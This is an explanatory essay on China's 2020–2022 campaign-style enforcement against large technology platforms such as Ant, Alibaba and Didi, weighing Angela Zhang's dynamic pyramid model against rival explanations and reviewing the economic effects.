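# China's campaign-style enforcement against technology platforms, 2020–2022, and its bearing on generative AI

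## What is campaign-style enforcement, and what happened in 2020–2022?

Campaign-style enforcement (*yundongshi zhifa* in Chinese) means enforcing the law in short, concentrated waves ordered by top political leaders, rather than steadily. Chinese authorities have used it against crime, corruption, pollution and risky lending. Between November 2020 and mid-2022, they used it against the country's largest internet companies. They stopped what would have been the world's largest share offering, imposed the biggest antitrust fine in Chinese history and removed the leading ride-hailing app from app stores. *High Wire* (2024), by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, examines this episode, which is usually called the tech crackdown. One of the agencies that led the crackdown now also regulates generative AI services, so the episode bears on what AI companies in China can expect.

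### How a campaign works

Feng (2019), in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward*, describes a campaign as an effort in which several agencies pool people, money and materials for a limited period, usually against an illegal practice, and involve the public and the media. Official names for campaigns include "special operation" and "centralized rectification".

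Campaigns usually follow much the same sequence. The top leadership signals, through a meeting communiqué or a direct instruction, that a problem has become a priority. Officials' careers depend on how their superiors rate them, as Zhang points out in *Agility Over Stability* (2022), so agencies hurry to act on the signal, including some that had shown little interest before. They pick a few prominent targets, punish them quickly and publicize the punishments. They order other firms to inspect themselves and correct any problems they find. After some months, the pressure drops and the agencies return to their ordinary work.

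In routine enforcement, an agency applies published rules case by case throughout the year, regardless of whether the leadership is paying attention. A company can therefore expect roughly the same penalty whenever it breaks a given rule. Campaigns remove that predictability, and some Chinese critics object to this. Qi Fanhua, a public administration scholar whose view Feng summarises, argues that harsher-than-normal penalties for the same violation are unfair, and that rules lose their authority once they become flexible.

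Van Rooij (2016), in *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, describes a pattern of long periods with few inspections, weak sanctions and strong influence by the regulated firms, interrupted by short periods of intense inspection and tough sanctions in which the firms lose much of that influence. He says Western law enforcement also runs campaigns, but he finds the political control and the preference for conspicuous targets, sometimes after a scandal, particularly Chinese.

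*Campaign-style enforcement* describes how a campaign changed poverty relief in one poor county in south-western China. A deputy county chief for agriculture used to run the work and had little power over officials who ignored it. A disciplinary case had to pass through the county government office, a party committee that usually met once a month and then the discipline inspectors, which gave the official plenty of time to lobby or bribe. In October 2015 the county set up a "command" under its party secretary. Its members included the heads of finance, education and the armed police, as well as a senior discipline inspector, and it could hold idle officials to account directly. Much of a campaign's force comes from changing what officials have to fear, often without giving them any new power over the public.

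Campaign-style enforcement is older than the agencies that now use it. Heilmann and Perry, in *Embracing Uncertainty*, trace it to what they call the Communist Party's "guerrilla policy style". In almost thirty years of fighting from a weaker position, the party's leaders learned to avoid binding commitments, to improvise, and to open a confrontation only when conditions favoured them. They kept these habits in government. Deng Xiaoping declared the mass campaign defunct in 1978, but Perry finds that it survived in a tamer form, the "managed campaign". Zhao Ziyang, a former party leader whom Zhang quotes, recalled that after he announced there would be no more mass campaigns, people still fell back on the old methods whenever they attacked anything.

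If Western regulators also run campaigns, revolutionary habit can hardly be the whole explanation. Feng also reports a simpler one from Wang Huning, who was an academic when he offered it in 1990 and later joined the Politburo Standing Committee. Wang argued that governing so large a society required more resources than the state had. A state without enough resources for constant inspection of everything can still use what it has to inspect one thing nationwide for six months.

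Pollution control is an example of how campaign-style enforcement tends to go wrong. Li Ganjie, a former environment minister, criticized local officials for ignoring polluters for years for the sake of growth, then shutting compliant factories along with the offenders when they came under strict inspection from above. Some closed small restaurants and removed household stoves. Feng lists food safety among the other fields where campaign-style enforcement has appeared.

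Finance had an earlier example in peer-to-peer lending, where websites matched borrowers with lenders outside the banks. According to Zhang, the number of these platforms grew from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015, while it was still unclear which regulator was responsible for them. Then one of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a Ponzi scheme that had cost more than 900,000 people almost 50 billion yuan, and protests broke out in 34 cities. After successive crackdowns, the banking regulators had all but closed the industry by late 2020.

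### The regulators and the platforms

Three agencies did most of the enforcement against the large platforms. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, is responsible for financial stability and has to bail out troubled banks, which made it warier of financial technology than some other regulators. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. The government created it in 2018 and gave it antitrust work previously split among three bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is both a party and a state body. It initially oversaw online content, and the 2018 reorganisation placed it directly under the party's Central Committee and added data security to its remit.

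For most of the 2010s these agencies and their predecessors left the platforms largely alone, mainly because the leadership wanted the sector to grow. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched "Internet Plus", a programme to spread digital technology through older industries. In its annual reports from 2018 to 2020, the council called for a "tolerant and cautious" approach to platforms. The 2020 report appeared in May, five months before the reversal.

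The regulators also lacked staff and settled law. One of the three old antitrust bodies had a team of about a dozen. Many platforms used a structure called the variable interest entity, in which foreigners buy shares in an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts. This gets round limits on foreign investment. Zhang explains that no agency wanted to legitimise the structure by reviewing it, so Alibaba and Tencent, the two largest internet groups, made hundreds of acquisitions without notifying the antitrust authority.

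### Ant Group: a listing stopped in ten days

Ant Group, an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba, ran the payment service Alipay and dealt in small loans, insurance and investment funds. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong in early November 2020, at a valuation of more than $310 billion. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, told a financial summit in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality, and he mocked the international Basel rules on bank capital as a club for the elderly.

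The response took ten days. On 31 October a financial stability committee under Vice Premier Liu He decided that similar financial businesses should face the same regulation, whatever kind of company ran them. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and Ant's executives. The same day they published draft rules requiring online lenders to put up at least 30 per cent of any loan they funded jointly with a bank. Banks had been providing almost 98 per cent in Ant's case. On 3 November, two days before trading was to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in the regulatory environment. President Xi Jinping reportedly ordered the suspension himself.

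Regulators had an ordinary problem to address, since a lender that bears little of the loss on its loans has reason to lend too freely. The central bank had been drafting stricter capital requirements for such companies since 2018. But regulators intervened in the style of a campaign. The securities regulator had just fast-tracked the listing, and the rules that stopped it were still in draft. Meanwhile, a newspaper affiliated with the central bank spent three days rebutting Ma's speech point by point.

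Some mobilisation began too early to be a reaction to Ma's speech. Von Carnap and Tan, in *Tech regulation in China brings in sweeping changes*, note that fourteen ministries and agencies launched "Operation Cyber Sword", a campaign on online markets, on the day he spoke. Its tasks included policing internet advertising and stopping illegal trade in animals and plants, which had little to do with Ant's lending. The general signal came on 11 December 2020, when the Politburo made stronger antitrust enforcement and curbs on the "excessive expansion of capital" a top priority.

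### Alibaba and Meituan: an old complaint and a new priority

Thirteen days later SAMR raided Alibaba, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The conduct at issue was already well known. Alibaba pressed merchants to sell on its platforms and not on its rivals', a demand known in the trade as "choose one from two". JD.com, its main competitor, had complained to the regulator in 2015 and gone to court in 2017. The authorities had handled complaints of this kind under weaker statutes, with fines low enough for companies to treat as a cost of business. TechNode's *What is forced exclusivity and why did it get Alibaba fined* (2021) reports that in November 2019 the regulator reminded more than 20 e-commerce companies at a forum in Hangzhou that forced exclusivity was illegal. The regulator did not open an antitrust case for another year.

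On 10 April 2021, SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan after an investigation that Caixin's *Alibaba Fined $2.8 Billion in Landmark China Antitrust Ruling* (2021) puts at four months. The fine was 4 per cent of the company's 2019 sales in China, according to the decision translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. It was about three times the previous antitrust record, set in 2015, which the law firm Han Kun puts at 6.088 billion yuan.

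The Alibaba case comes closest to ordinary law of the three main cases. SAMR applied a statute in force since 2008, defined the market, laid out its evidence in a long public decision and stopped short of the maximum fine. But nobody tested its reasoning, and Alibaba thanked the regulator after the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, the company received the formal objections on 6 April and waived its rights to comment, mount a defence and have a hearing, so that SAMR could issue its decision four days later. Large cases of this type can take years.

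SAMR's next steps were part of the campaign. Alongside the fine, it published a guidance letter with sixteen requests, some on matters well outside the exclusivity case, such as data protection and dispute resolution. Zhang notes that the letter was not legally binding, but Alibaba had to confirm its compliance for three years. Within days, SAMR and other authorities summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to correct their own practices, and the companies publicly promised to obey. In late April, SAMR opened a similar exclusivity case against the food-delivery company Meituan. The case ended in October 2021 with a fine that brought the two companies' total to $3.3 billion, so Meituan's share was roughly half a billion.

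Routine enforcement continued alongside the campaign. By von Carnap and Tan's figures, SAMR investigated more than 3,000 cases of unfair competition in the first half of 2021 and collected 206 million yuan in fines, an average of less than 70,000 yuan a case. Alibaba's fine alone was almost ninety times the 206 million yuan total. The comparison is rough because the cases fall under different statutes, but it gives an idea of how much a campaign emphasizes punishing one company as an example to others.

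### Didi, and the spread of the campaign

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. The CAC had reportedly urged it to wait and examine its data security first, out of concern that foreign authorities might obtain its data. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review. It barred Didi from registering new users and had its app removed from Chinese app stores, and a team from seven national regulators moved into the company's offices, according to KrASIA's *China launches 6-month intensive campaign to set big tech straight*.

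China already had a cybersecurity law and a set of review procedures, but no published precedent for using them on a company like this. The authorities wrote much of the law as they went. Within days the State Council called for tighter oversight of foreign listings, and the CAC drafted rules that would make data-rich companies pass a security review before listing abroad. Earlier campaigns had also shaped the law. *Rule of Law with Chinese Characteristics* (Biddulph, Cooney and Zhu, 2012) uses a campaign from 2004 to 2007 to examine how enforcement drives help make Chinese law.

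Didi left the New York exchange on 10 June 2022. On 21 July the CAC fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and also penalised senior executives. The agency cited three statutes, including a personal information law passed after the review began. Critics objected that it was punishing past conduct under a new rule. SAMR had published its full decision on Alibaba, but the CAC issued only a brief announcement and a question-and-answer text for the press, in which it accused Didi of feigning compliance. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the fine each violation accounted for.

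July 2021 was probably the campaign's busiest month. SAMR blocked a merger of two game-streaming sites in which Tencent had an interest, ordered Tencent's music business to give up exclusive deals with record labels, and fined several companies for past acquisitions they had not reported. The maximum fine for failing to report an acquisition was only 500,000 yuan, and SAMR did not reverse the acquisitions.

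Late in the month the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which had played little part until then, began its own six-month campaign. It covered 22 practices, as Shen reports in *Beijing launches fresh crackdown on internet industry misconduct*. These included misleading pop-ups and the transfer of personal data without consent. The ministry also targeted companies that blocked links to their competitors' sites, as Tencent's WeChat was well known for doing. Companies had to begin by investigating themselves.

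The authorities had eased off by mid-2022, when the market value of the big platforms was far below its peak. They fined Didi in July, but that settled a case from the year before. The enlarged enforcement apparatus remained in place, however. The State Council had raised SAMR's antitrust bureau to vice-ministerial rank in November 2021, and Zhang reports plans to expand it from about 40 officials to 150 within five years. In August 2022, the first revision of the antitrust law in fourteen years came into force.

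## Why does Chinese regulation swing between neglect and crackdown?

Angela Zhang argues that the leaders who can change policy are usually the last to learn that something has gone wrong. Officials below them have little reason to report problems in an industry the leaders want to grow, so the problems build up until there is a crisis. The leaders then demand action, and the same officials hurry to show that they are obeying, often by doing too much. She calls this the dynamic pyramid model.

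### The dynamic pyramid

Angela Zhang's model develops an argument from her 2022 article, which used the acronym HAPPY to describe a system in which decision-making is hierarchical, the top leadership adaptable, regulators parochial and firms pliant, while the public has to "yelp" to be heard. Zhang treated hierarchy as the dominant feature and the other four as partly its products. *High Wire* keeps the same players but sorts the argument into a hierarchical structure, a volatile process and a fragile outcome, according to HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024). She compares the volatility to a pendulum that swings from lax regulation to harsh enforcement and then to easing.

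Party leaders, at the top of the hierarchy, base their claim to rule on economic growth, social stability and nationalism, which can conflict. They have enormous power, but they are generalists with little time for any one industry, and they depend on lower-level officials to tell them what is happening in it.

Regulators, on the second tier, know the industry much better. They want to please their superiors, who decide their careers, and to defend their jurisdiction against other agencies. Moving early against a favoured industry is risky for them. Zhang adds that Xi's anti-corruption drive has made officials more reluctant to take the initiative, for fear of making a mistake.

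The firms, the third group involved, want room to expand and rarely challenge an agency in court, so they obey orders while trying to influence the next ones. Their well-connected investors stand to lose money if regulators act. The firms also hire former officials and sponsor academics, who can tell them how regulators are thinking. While officials were drafting the e-commerce law of 2018, representatives of Alibaba and Tencent got reports to Xi and to the premier, Li Keqiang. Both leaders endorsed the companies' view that the law should promote development, and the drafters dropped or weakened many of the stricter duties. Zhang told the magazine The Wire China that the Internet Plus programme also began as a proposal from Tencent's founder, Pony Ma.

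At the bottom are the people who use the platforms or work through them, such as shoppers, small merchants, drivers and couriers. They feel the harm first, but a single claim is usually too small to be worth pursuing, and censorship makes it hard to complain together. Some have gone on strike, and one courier set himself on fire over unpaid wages. The courts offer limited help, since Zhang finds that judges appear to favour the large platforms, according to Yan's (2025) review of *High Wire*. Zhang collected more than 1,000 judgments involving these companies, which could show how strong that tendency is, but Yan regrets that the book gives the judgments very little space.

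### One full swing, from Ant's growth to the easing of 2022

A cycle begins when the leadership signals that it wants an industry to grow. In Ant's case, regulators went along willingly. Alibaba launched an online money market fund, Yu'e Bao, in 2013, and it soon became the largest in China. The central bank wanted to liberalise finance, and it supported the fund at first because the fund helped by offering savers better rates than banks did. The central bank began to impose limits only in 2017.

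Ant also made itself hard to classify. Almost 90 per cent of its revenue came from financial services, but it presented itself as a technology company and dropped the word "Financial" from its name a few months before the planned listing. The technology label helped it avoid some banking rules. It also raised Ant's valuation, because investors were paying about four times as much for each yuan of a technology firm's earnings as for a bank's. Ant's shareholders included members of the political elite, the national pension fund and several large state banks, all of whom would lose if regulators intervened.

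These conditions produce what Zhang calls a regulatory lag, the delay between a harm becoming visible and the top leadership acting on it. By the time the leaders respond, the problem has usually become serious and changing course is difficult, she says in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*.

The lag ended with Jack Ma's speech. Zhang argues that regulators then stopped holding back information and took the matter to the top leaders. Once the leaders had suspended the listing, agencies with no responsibility for finance joined in. Zhang says in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, that these agencies wanted to show loyalty. A campaign also gives agencies a rare chance to take on new powers with the leadership's approval.

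Regulators then over-enforce because little restrains them. In January 2021 the central bank published draft rules on online payments that included breaking up dominant companies, although it has no authority to enforce the antitrust law and that law did not provide for breaking up a firm that abused its dominance. Zhang contrasts this with the United States, where a federal judge dismissed the government's antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021 despite strong public pressure to rein in the company.

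The final step is easing. Zhang dates its first clear signals to early 2022, about eighteen months after the campaign began, when investors had fled and the economy was slowing. She thinks the leaders changed direction so abruptly because they had again been slow to learn about the damage.

Regulators remain nervous after a crackdown eases. In December 2023 the gaming regulator published draft rules that lawyers had already seen in earlier versions, and the market reacted so badly that, in Zhang's view, every agency now has to be extremely cautious. That caution lets new problems build up, so the cycle can start again. Yeo (2025), reviewing *High Wire* in *Pacific Affairs*, says instead that the party-state uses the loss of market confidence to justify further intervention. Yeo's version implies more intervention just after a crackdown, whereas Zhang's implies less. The gaming episode fits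 Zhang's version better, but it is only one case.

### How well does the evidence support the model?

The public parts of the cycle are well documented. Enforcement was light while the State Council called for tolerance, and SAMR's cases multiplied after the Politburo's signal in December 2020. ProMarket, a website on competition policy, counts 107 antitrust decisions against digital platforms by the end of 2024. All but five concerned mergers that companies had failed to report. The fines totaled more than 22 billion yuan, and Alibaba's made up about four-fifths of that.

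The claim about information is much harder to check because outsiders do not know what regulators told the leaders or when. Zhang relies on press reports for the claim that officials reported Ma's speech to the top leaders, and she largely infers their earlier silence from the lack of action. But many of the problems were public. Besides JD.com's complaints and the Ezubao protests, there was a national uproar in 2018 after drivers using Didi's car-sharing service murdered several passengers. The leaders could hardly have missed all of this. If they knew but preferred growth, the delay would have looked the same from outside.

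That seems the likelier explanation for Alibaba, whose conduct was simple and notorious. A lack of information is more plausible for Ant, where the danger lay in how it divided its loans with the banks. Even so, the leadership had set up the financial stability committee in 2017 to keep new financial products from escaping supervision.

Regulators were also less passive than the model implies. The central bank followed its 2018 drafts with more rules in the summer of 2020, and proposed others after Ant filed to list. Zhang told The Wire China that the bank had learned from the failures of two private financial groups, Anbang and Tomorrow. She argues that most other agencies suffer little when their supervision fails. This suggests a narrower and more testable claim, that agencies stay passive unless they will suffer from a failure themselves.

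Online content is another exception. Zhang herself says that China has controlled online speech strictly from the start. The Wire China (2023) likewise describes the rules on recommendation algorithms as the latest in a long series on how information is produced and distributed. The pendulum therefore applies mainly where the leaders want both growth and control and have to choose between them.

The agencies did not always overreach during the crackdown. Defining the market is often the hardest part of proving dominance, and SAMR's draft antitrust guidelines of November 2020 would have let it skip that step in difficult cases. The final version, published three months later at the height of the campaign, dropped this provision and gave companies more room to defend themselves, evidently because lobbying still worked.

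Several kinds of evidence would count against the model: years of steady enforcement against large companies while the leadership was still promoting their growth, a wave of penalties that agencies began without any signal from above, or documents showing that the leaders had been well informed all along. Peer-to-peer lending already does not fit the last phase well, since regulators had not eased their crackdowns on it by the time they turned to the platforms. Perhaps the leaders relent only when they still need the industry, but then easing depends on the industry's value to them and is not a regular part of the cycle.

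Yeo also points out that researchers have yet to identify the conditions under which a lenient phase turns into a strict one. Caixin Global (2025) reported that, after a relatively relaxed period, regulators were again examining the platforms' pricing, employment protections and algorithms. Zhang's model allows for this renewed scrutiny, but it would also have allowed for several more years of leniency, because the last crackdown made regulators cautious. The model does not specify how long a phase lasts or how bad a problem must become before regulators act, so the timing of events can hardly contradict it.

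Zhang also applies the model beyond technology. By Yan's account, the book extends it to private tutoring, the property market, the one-child policy and "zero-Covid", and a talk at the University of Oxford added the demographic crisis. The pandemic fits the model well. Local officials in Wuhan ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks, a documented failure to pass information upwards. A national lockdown effort followed, and the government later dropped its restrictions almost overnight. The one-child policy fits less well, since the state enforced it for more than three decades. Covering both delays of weeks and policies that lasted for decades supports the model's general point that a rigid hierarchy corrects its mistakes late, but makes it less useful for explaining why the leaders turned on the platforms specifically in late 2020.

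### Did the 2018 reforms make the crackdown possible?

The main rival explanation, "domain-specific centralization", puts more weight on how the agencies were organised. It holds that the government reorganisation of 2018 concentrated authority within particular fields, such as antitrust or data security, without creating a single regulator for the whole internet. Agencies with overlapping duties had previously been able to block one another or leave a difficult problem to someone else. The reorganisation reduced the number of agencies that had to agree before any of them could act.

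How centralised a regulatory field is depends on how many agencies must consent, how freely the lead agency can decide, and how closely that agency is tied to the party. The three fields at the centre of the crackdown were centralised to different degrees.

| Field | Position after the 2018 reforms | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (least centralised) | Three agencies, down from four, with a committee to coordinate them | Ant: the securities regulator rushed the listing through while the central bank was trying to restrain the company, and the leadership stopped it at the last moment |
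| Antitrust | One agency, down from three, but still inside a large ministry | Alibaba: a long public decision under an existing law |
| Data security (most centralised) | The CAC in sole charge, directly under the party's Central Committee | Didi: swift action, a heavy fine and little published reasoning |

This explains why the agencies' methods differed, which Zhang's model leaves open. If every agency was responding to the same signal from the same leaders, their methods should have been more alike. The CAC's position as a party body is probably the best part of the explanation, because party bodies do not have to meet the same legal standards of transparency as ordinary government agencies. Labour protection also provides some support, since authority over platform workers remained scattered and the leadership's demands in that area produced little real enforcement.

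However, the comparison rests on one main case per field, and the cases differed in other ways. Ant was two days from trading, so any intervention would have looked abrupt. Didi had reportedly ignored the CAC's advice. Three cases also cannot establish so odd a pattern, with disorder at low centralisation, orderly procedure at moderate centralisation and arbitrary action at high centralisation.

Timing is the larger difficulty, because the authorities stopped Ant's listing 32 months after the reorganisation of March 2018. For most of that time the State Council was still asking regulators to be tolerant. SAMR was preparing by 2019, when its antitrust bureau began studying competition among internet companies, but it brought no case against Alibaba until the political signal came. Proponents of this explanation accept the point and describe the reforms as a precondition for the crackdown,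 without which enforcement would have been slower and more fragmented.

The reforms therefore work better as an addition to Zhang's model than as a replacement for it. They help explain which agencies could act quickly and how each acted, while the political signal explains when they began. The two accounts are in some tension, because Zhang stresses rivalry among regulators and the reforms were supposed to reduce it. But Yeo notes that rivalries persisted even inside the merged SAMR, and a reorganisation can settle which agency is in charge of antitrust while leaving that agency in competition with the central bank, as the draft payment rules suggest.

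### Party control, inequality and rivalry with the United States

Other explanations focus on what the leaders wanted. Some critics see the crackdown as a bid for party control over private business. According to Zhang's summary, the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette linked it to the party congress of October 2022 and argued that it gave officials a chance to prove their loyalty and competence. Zhang thinks it is too simple to call the crackdown a deliberate assault on private business, since regulators had legitimate grounds for acting in each case. But she concedes to Hendrix that the campaign became partly political once it spread from Ant to the whole sector.

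The two views overlap more than this suggests, because officials competing to prove their loyalty are also central to Zhang's mechanism. They differ mostly on whether the leaders were reacting to a problem or looking for an opportunity. Yan finds the book "quite diplomatic" about Xi's role, and the model makes this question harder to answer by treating the top leaders as a single player. Ma's return to public life in 2025 suggests that control mattered at least to the settlement afterwards. The Institute of Geoeconomics, in *Harnessing China's tech giants*, interprets his return as the rehabilitation of private entrepreneurs on the government's terms.

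"Common prosperity", Xi's programme for spreading wealth more evenly, explains the attention to couriers and small merchants better than it explains the timing of the crackdown. Zhang's own figures show that China's Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, had stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 for decades.

Rivalry with the United States explains the Didi case well, since that case involved worries about foreign access to data, but it fits the Ant case badly. Ant's listing would have been a major success for the new technology exchange that China had created partly to keep such companies at home. Leaders thinking mainly about the rivalry would have had good reason to let it go ahead.

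In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers (2023) identifies six goals rather than a single motive. They include managing economic risk, controlling content, correcting market imbalances and supporting technological development. This is probably closer to how a government decides, and it is compatible with Zhang's model, which is more about how China regulates than why. However, the six goals do not explain why officials pursued them all at once after years of inaction, so some account of mobilisation is still necessary.

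Yan objects more fundamentally that much of this may not be regulation at all. She finds that Zhang applies the word "regulatory" loosely, to attacks, campaigns and headaches among other things, when Chinese practice often has little to do with the Western concept. She recalls that, before the CAC existed, online companies typically kept a room in their offices for the police, who could unplug the broadband connection if they wanted immediate control. Companies must now have a party branch, which Yan says directly controls their major decisions and makes regulation in the Western sense largely redundant.

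The objection is stronger for Alibaba than for Ant. Competition lawyers anywhere would recognise SAMR's decision on Alibaba, though not the company's surrender of its right to a hearing. The suspension of Ant's listing is much closer to what Yan describes.

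## What did the crackdown achieve, and what did its volatility cost?

The crackdown settled several problems that regulators had left alone for most of a decade. Early in 2023, Stanford University's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy asked specialists what the crackdown had accomplished (DigiChina, 2023). An analyst at the research firm Trivium China called the results mixed but cited decisive change in financial technology. Banking regulators took clear charge of the sector, and strict capital requirements forced online lenders to change how they made money. A contributor from the Peterson Institute, a Washington think tank, added that Ant had to sell half of its lending business to state companies and that Jack Ma lost control of the company.

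Leaving such lenders alone also did harm. Another contributor put investors' losses from the collapse of peer-to-peer lending, many of them borne by ordinary savers, at 800 billion yuan. Regulators who had seen this had good reason to prefer a rough intervention to none.

The fines on Alibaba and Meituan made it dangerous for a platform to openly forbid merchants from selling elsewhere. SAMR also gained real influence over the platforms' acquisitions. In the first half of 2026 it attached conditions to Tencent's purchase of the audio platform Ximalaya, according to *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报* (陈, 2026), a newspaper account of SAMR's half-year results.

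Supporters of the crackdown also point to its speed. The asset manager Invesco argues in *China's 'Big Tech' crackdown* that China was only catching up with richer countries after years of loose oversight, and that it finished in four months a case that might take them years. But those four months don't include the roughly five years between JD.com's first complaint and the opening of the investigation, and a campaign's speed does little to help merchants while they wait for one to start.

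It is harder to say whether the crackdown moved money into "hard tech", the semiconductors and other advanced technologies that the leadership valued more than shopping apps. An adviser to the Center for Strategic and International Studies told DigiChina that encouraging this shift was one of the reasons for the crackdown, and that Alibaba and Baidu had invested more in chip design and AI. American export controls gave both companies a strong reason to do so regardless of the crackdown.

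### What did investors and workers lose?

Zhang puts the loss in the companies' market value at more than $1 trillion. By May 2022 two indices of Chinese technology shares had fallen by about two-thirds from their February 2021 peaks, Fortune (2022) reported. The crackdown was only one cause. American regulators were also threatening to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges in a dispute over access to the companies' financial records, and China's pandemic restrictions were slowing the economy.

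Not all of the lost market value is a loss to society. A company's value should fall if regulation stops it from lending almost entirely at the banks' risk or from tying merchants to its platforms. The wasteful part is the extra discount that investors demand because they cannot tell which company or practice the authorities will target next, and nobody has separated that discount from the rest of the loss.

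Workers lost opportunities too. A Rhodium Group analyst told DigiChina that growth in new hiring at the leading ride-hailing, e-commerce, gaming and social media companies was 50 per cent lower in December 2021 than a year earlier, while technology companies elsewhere were hiring rapidly. Private tutoring companies fared worst because they had to abandon their main business and re-register as non-profits.

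Zhang's other complaint is that the incumbents stayed dominant, and SAMR's food safety penalties in April 2026 support her. The companies punished were Pinduoduo, Meituan, JD.com, Douyin and three Alibaba businesses, most of which were already household names before the crackdown. These companies do compete fiercely with one another. In early 2026 Alibaba was promising to keep investing in food delivery and quick commerce until it had the largest market share, according to The Low Down, a consultancy's newsletter. So the crackdown may have encouraged competition among large companies without making room for new ones.

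### Did startups benefit?

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, reports that antitrust enforcement against dominant companies in China hurt newcomers, at least in the short run, although such enforcement is supposed to help them. The full study was published in *Management Science* as *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2025).

They use difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of the Platform Guidelines, the antitrust rules for online platforms that took effect on 7 February 2021. This method measures how much one group changed after an event and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that the event should not have affected. If the two groups were following similar trends beforehand, the remaining difference is the estimated effect of the event.

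The exposed group consists of 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com, Meituan or Didi already had a strong presence, through its own business or a stake in a leading company. Online music, freight logistics, fitness apps and school tutoring are among them. The comparison group consists of 127 other industries. An earlier version of the study, the 2023 working paper *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, covers 19,196 new companies and 16,984 investments in the twelve months on either side of the change. It leaves out investments by the six platforms because the rules were meant to restrain those directly.

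In simplified form, the researchers estimate this equation for each industry *i* and month *t*:

log(1 + *y*ᵢₜ) = *β* × (exposedᵢ × afterₜ) + industry effectᵢ + month effectₜ + errorᵢₜ

The variable *y* is the number of venture investments or of new startups. The industry effect controls for lasting differences between industries, such as music and logistics, and the month effect controls for anything that hit all industries at once. The coefficient *β* measures the additional change in the exposed industries after February 2021.

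In the published version, monthly investments fell by 22.66 per cent and startup entry by 17.37 per cent relative to the comparison group. Seed funding and other early rounds fell most. New startups in the exposed industries were less likely to resemble the big platforms.

The exposed industries fell behind the others in investment mostly because investment in the other industries grew. In the working paper's raw averages, an exposed industry went from 3.43 investments a month to 3.08, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, while the average for the other industries rose from 3.84 to 5.18. Startup entry, by contrast, fell in both groups, by about half in the exposed industries and a third in the others.

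Rong and colleagues tested the result in several ways. The two groups of industries had followed similar paths before the rules took effect. The result held when they dropped six education industries, which the tutoring restrictions of July 2021 had hit, and when they compared the exposed industries only with the most similar of the other industries. They also picked 41 industries at random and labelled them as exposed, repeated this 500 times, and got an average effect close to zero.

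That last test makes a chance result unlikely, but it cannot rule out some other shock that fell mainly on consumer internet services. The "before" year was the first year of the pandemic, which may have made online businesses unusually attractive. Investors may also have moved money from the exposed industries into the comparison group, which is roughly what the leadership was hoping for. The researchers found little sign of money going abroad, but a move within China would lower investment in one group and raise it in the other, so the estimate would overstate the loss to the economy as a whole.

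### Strict rules or sudden enforcement?

Rong and colleagues blame uncertainty. Investors could no longer tell which business models would remain acceptable as a company grew, so they became cautious about funding new ones. If they are right, enforcing the same rules more steadily would have done less damage.

The study cannot really test this, because strict rules and sudden enforcement both arrived after its single dividing line, February 2021. A perfectly predictable rule could also have reduced investment. Venture funds often make their money when a larger company buys a startup they have backed, and the guidelines made such purchases harder for the largest buyers. Even investors who fully understood the new rules would have had a reason to pay less for startups in those markets.

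The working paper's monthly estimates offer limited, mixed evidence on whether enforcement itself deterred investors. Among the first six months, the largest shortfall in investment came in July 2021, when the authorities acted against Didi and the tutoring companies. This suggests investors were reacting to enforcement as well as to the text of the guidelines. However, there was no shortfall in November or December 2020, after the authorities stopped Ant's listing and the Politburo announced its new priority. If sudden intervention frightened startup investors, they should probably have reacted then. The monthly estimates are imprecise, and either pattern could be partly noise.

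Rong and colleagues also note that researchers have found similar side effects from privacy laws in Europe and California. Those laws went through ordinary legislation and gave companies time to prepare, so some of the chilling effect in China is likely due to strict regulation in general. The study is good evidence that the crackdown did not help startups in its first year, but weaker evidence that volatility was the reason.

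### How could 2021 also be a record year for venture capital?

A lecturer at Leiden University told DigiChina that the episode was neither about "tech" nor a "crackdown", and preferred "rectification" because "crackdown" suggests that things later return to normal. The campaign left robotics, corporate software, semiconductors and biotechnology nearly or completely untouched, and venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021, the campaign's most intense year.

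The record is compatible with the findings on startups because it concerns the whole technology sector, while the findings concern only part of it. The working paper's averages imply that investments across all 168 industries rose by about a quarter in the year after the guidelines. The main sample also excludes 16 industries that the government was promoting under its "Made in China 2025" plan, which covers robots, new information technology and advanced medical devices. Those are close to the fields the lecturer described as unaffected. When the researchers added the 16 industries back, the exposed industries still did worse than the rest.

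So the lecturer is right that "tech" is too broad a word for what the authorities targeted, and the crackdown did not frighten investors away from Chinese technology in general, at least in 2021. Neither finding covers the period after early 2022, when the market losses were worst.

The objection to "crackdown" is only half convincing, because the new laws and larger agencies remained but the intensity of enforcement did not. By January 2023 the Trivium analyst thought SAMR had signalled that it would go easy on enforcement, and the national legislature had just invited a professor who recommended a lighter touch. A company deciding how much to spend on compliance has to consider how likely a penalty is as well as what the law requires.

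### Did companies keep to the rules afterwards?

Chinese authorities have run repeated campaigns against privacy violations by mobile apps since 2019. Officials order a market-wide review of apps, and developers must correct any violations within a short time or have their apps removed from the app stores. For *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Jing, Li and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who had worked on apps during these campaigns.

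The engineers described some improvements, but also a good deal of confusion. Different app stores sent them inconsistent reports on the same app, and they had trouble confirming whether the reported problems were real. They had little support for studying the law or checking their own apps, and they worried about who would be blamed for violations. The researchers also say some developers may use technical tricks to get past the reviews.

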